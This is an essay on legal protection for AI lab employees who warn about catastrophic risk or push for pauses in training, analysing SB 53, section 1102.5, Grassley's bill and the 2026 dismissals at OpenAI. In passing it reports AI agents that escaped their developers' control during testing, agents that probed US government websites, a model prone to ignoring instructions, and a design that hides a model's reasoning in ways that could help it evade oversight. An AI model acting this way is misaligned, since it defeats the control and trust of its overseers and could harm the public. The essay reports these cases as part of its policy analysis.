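### When the danger itself is in dispute

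Suppose tests suggest that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and a researcher argues that training should stop. Managers who agreed that the risk was catastrophic would struggle to explain why they had not already paused, so a company that keeps training will usually claim that the risk is smaller than she thinks or that its safeguards are adequate. If it later fires her, its lawyers can use the same claim to deny that the danger rule covered her report.

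The reasonable cause standard helps her somewhat, because experts can disagree and all be reasonable. A dispute about severity therefore lowers a, but not to zero. If the dispute cut a from 0.8 to 0.4, her expected loss in the illustrative example would rise from $0.6 million to $0.8 million.

The chance of retaliation may also rise with the stakes. A manager who would tolerate a complaint about a minor bug might retaliate over one that could delay a flagship model. If r rose to 0.7 while a was 0.4, the expected loss would be $1.12 million, more than the $0.9 million she faced when her chance of protection was only 0.2. Tying protection to the stakes therefore achieves little if the company's motive to retaliate grows faster than the protection does.

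The employer also controls most of the evidence. If the researcher sued, she would have to show that she had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk, and by then she would probably have lost access to the test results. She could demand documents during the lawsuit, but the model might be in use long before she got them.

California Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI suggests how hard it can be to obtain evidence even with a state's legal powers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The complaint also claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. The case is contested, but if these allegations are even roughly accurate, a dismissed engineer acting alone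 would struggle to obtain evidence.

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did. But Hugging Face could do so only because it was the victim. If a model behaves dangerously without leaving the company's own computers, there may be no outsider to disclose it.

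A lower threshold would help the researcher somewhat. Under Grassley's bill, she would not need to show that more than 50 people could be hurt, so it would hardly matter if the company disagreed with her about whether 30 or 300 people were in danger. But near a pause threshold, the main dispute would be whether the company had responded appropriately, and a developer could argue that continuing with closer monitoring was enough.

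### Rewriting a promise to pause

A clear promise avoids much of this argument. If a large developer promises in its framework to stop training when a model passes a particular test and the safeguards are not ready, any employee may report, without estimating casualties, that the company kept training. But the company wrote the promise and can remove it.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the change also gives employees less to report.

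Suppose SB 53 covers Anthropic. Before the change, an employee who saw the company continue without adequate safeguards could have reported that it was breaking its own framework. After the change, the same conduct might comply with the framework as long as a competitor was close behind. She could perhaps argue that Anthropic's lead was large enough for a pause, but that would be another dispute about facts her employer knows best.

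SB 53's rule that companies publish changes within 30 days is a weak check. The text published by the California Legislature does not require anyone to approve a change, and it sets no standard for the company's justification. A company could probably satisfy the rule by writing that its competitors had made no similar promise.

The 30 days also leave a gap between changing a framework and publishing the change. A company could delete its pause pledge on Monday, resume training on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. An employee who read the public version on Wednesday would reasonably conclude that the company was breaking it. Section 1102.5 should protect her report even if the unpublished change turns out to be valid. The change may not be valid yet, since SB 53 requires the company both to publish a framework and to comply with it. She could argue that the published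 pledge binds the company until it publishes a replacement, but a court would have to decide.

A company that rewrites its framework may also commit other breaches in the process. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees can report a company that fails to publish a justification for the change. SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the company revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. If the framework promises that a safety committee will review every change, and the chief executive deletes the pause pledge without consulting the committee, an employee could report that the company ignored its own procedure.

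The justification itself must not be materially misleading about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A company might say it dropped the pledge because new research had made it unnecessary, while internal emails showed that executives dropped it to meet a launch date. A whistleblower would then have a promising case, although the company could argue that both reasons were true.

None of this helps an employee who accepts that the company changed its framework properly and honestly but thinks the change was reckless. She has no breach to report and must rely on a danger rule. This is the best argument for having one alongside the framework rules, because a company that deletes its own promises still can't change the Legislature's definition of catastrophic risk. It is also an argument for a lower severity threshold, because once the promise is gone, she has no protected way to report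 a danger below the threshold.

Federal preemption could make this problem much worse. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. It would have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Unless federal law replaced those duties, most of the breaches that SB 53 lets employees report would no longer have counted as breaches. Wiblin strongly opposes the draft and reports that Anthropic has said it will rewrite the preemption language.

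The same draft would have limited what the government could do with a warning. To halt training, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to persuade a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly have met the draft's "present or impending" test. An employee considering whether to risk $2 million would also want to know that her report might be fully protected and still have almost no chance of causing a pause.

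### Refusing, arguing, signing and resigning

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who give information to someone with authority. An employee who wants her company to pause development might instead refuse to work on the model, argue for a pause in a meeting, sign a public letter or resign. The law treats these choices very differently.

| Form of resistance | SB 53's danger rule | Section 1102.5 | Grassley's bill | Federal labor law |
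|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a listed recipient | Protected if the danger is catastrophic | Protected if she suspects a violation | Protected if she reports a violation, a security vulnerability or a poor response to danger | Only if it concerns working conditions and involves coworkers |
| Refusal to work | Not protected | Protected if the work would break the law | Not expressly protected | Possible for a group acting over its own working conditions |
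| Internal dissent | Only if it discloses a qualifying danger | Only if it discloses a suspected violation | Only if it provides qualifying information | Possible if she speaks for coworkers about working conditions |
| Public letter | Not expressly protected | Not expressly protected | Not expressly protected | Doubtful if the letter is about danger to the public |
| Resignation | Not expressly protected | Not expressly protected | Not expressly protected, but reports by former employees are | Not generally protected as such |

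Refusal may be the most direct way to slow a project, especially if the people who refuse are hard to replace. Section 1102.5(c) protects refusals to break the law, but it omits the words "reasonable cause to believe," which appear in the rule on reports. An employee who refuses to train a model may therefore have to show that the training really would have been illegal.

If a company's framework promised to stop training at a certain capability level, an engineer who refused to continue past that level could argue that further work would violate SB 53. If the company had already removed the promise, section 1102.5(c) would give her little help, however great the danger. She could report the danger to her manager under SB 53 and then refuse to work, but the company could still fire her if it could prove that it did so because of the refusal and not the report.

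The text of Grassley's bill, published by the U.S. Senate, has the same gap. It covers lawful acts "in providing information" and participation in official investigations, but doesn't mention refusing work. Congress could fill the gap by protecting anyone who refuses work that she reasonably believes creates a substantial and specific danger. Companies would fairly object that one engineer could then halt a project. A compromise might protect the engineer from dismissal while letting the company assign the work to somebody else.

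Internal dissent is harder to classify. An opinion such as "We should not release this model" is far less likely to qualify as a disclosure than information such as "The model passed the nerve agent test, and the filter failed in a third of our trials." An employee who expects trouble should therefore put the facts behind her objection in writing.

During an argument about whether to pause, her managers are likely to know those facts already, but that should not defeat her claim. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 can protect a report even when the recipient already knew about the violation. SB 53 uses the same word, "disclosing," so courts would probably read its danger rule the same way.

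Whistleblower law gives public letters the least protection because it does not list the public as a recipient. Federal labor law may fill only part of this gap. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Safety and Health* page, the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity," in which employees come together to improve their workplace, including its safety. That would cover two engineers who complain together about exhausting hours before a launch, but it is much less clear that it covers engineers who warn that a model might endanger strangers.

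Protection could depend on what the letter says. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked for an end to restrictive agreements and for protection from retaliation, which are at least partly about how companies treat their staff. A letter that asks the government to slow AI development has a weaker connection to working conditions. In California, it might instead count as political activity, which sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code stop employers from controlling. Those sections have no severity threshold, but they would not excuse an employee who revealed confidential test results in the letter.

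An employee who resigns no longer needs protection from dismissal, but she may still need it from blacklisting, a lawsuit or threats to her equity. Grassley's bill would cover some of these if she also made a protected report, because it applies to former employees. It would not reward or compensate her for resigning.

### Dissent and pauses in 2026

Far more AI employees resisted publicly in 2026 than in 2024. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing" and was one of three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, wrote that she had signed with 1,385 others and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier labs. Her post is reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

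Only 13 people had signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier. The attack is a much better explanation for the increase than SB 53, which took effect between the two letters but doesn't protect public letters. The number of signatures probably also encouraged more people to sign. A company would have more trouble dismissing a tenth of its staff than one critic, so each new signature reduces r for everyone else.

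Whistleblower law appears to have played an even smaller part in Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives," according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI. Huo reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision and that his warning attracted lawmakers' attention.

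Some employees spoke out without leaving. On 10 September Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Korbak was describing tolerance that OpenAI could withdraw. SB 53 would probably not have protected either post, even if the men had sent them to the attorney general. The harm Balesni described far exceeded the law's threshold of 50 deaths, but his post did not identify a specific danger arising from OpenAI's activities.

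OpenAI dismissed both men and Wang on 1 October. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, partly through disappearing messages. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats. Balesni denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the reasons for the dismissals a pretext. OpenAI replied that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

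Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither, probably, can most of OpenAI's remaining staff, whose willingness to speak depends on what they believe about r. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three researchers warned in their letter that the dismissals, and the way people discussed them, had chilled the company's culture of open disagreement. If OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, it could reassure its staff by explaining them, but it has said that it generally keeps employment matters private.

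The investigation reportedly began after an article about Astra, a model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning less visible to humans. All three researchers had campaigned to keep AI systems' reasoning open to inspection. This concern is important when a company is deciding whether to pause, because people who cannot see how a model reasons may not notice it evading their control. It would also be very difficult to report under either severity threshold, because less visible reasoning makes many disasters harder to prevent without pointing to any particular one. A court might treat it like Chambers's budget request, as a possible cause of danger rather than a danger itself.

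OpenAI did pause some of its work in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had stopped deployment-focused training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. The Standard reports that OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it considered unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions.

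These decisions followed incidents and internal tests. Employees must have run the tests and investigated the incidents, so they presumably influenced the outcome, but that work was part of their jobs. There is no public evidence that a protected report under SB 53 caused any of the pauses. Grassley's bill can't have had any legal effect on them, because Legal 500 described it as still pending in November.

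Wiblin thinks staff pressure has a remarkable record of changing AI companies' behavior, partly because the companies fear losing talented people. This is plausible and would explain how dissent can succeed without legal protection. But OpenAI's dismissals are weak evidence for his view. The company said it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. One of these was to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, which Altman had made on 12 September, almost three weeks before the dismissals.

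SB 53 may have had effects that the public can't see. For example, a covered employee could have warned Bonta's office privately. His complaint against OpenAI quotes a warning by current and former employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control," but it is unclear whether any of them also sent him a protected report. His office's first yearly summary of reports may at least show whether covered employees have begun to use the law.
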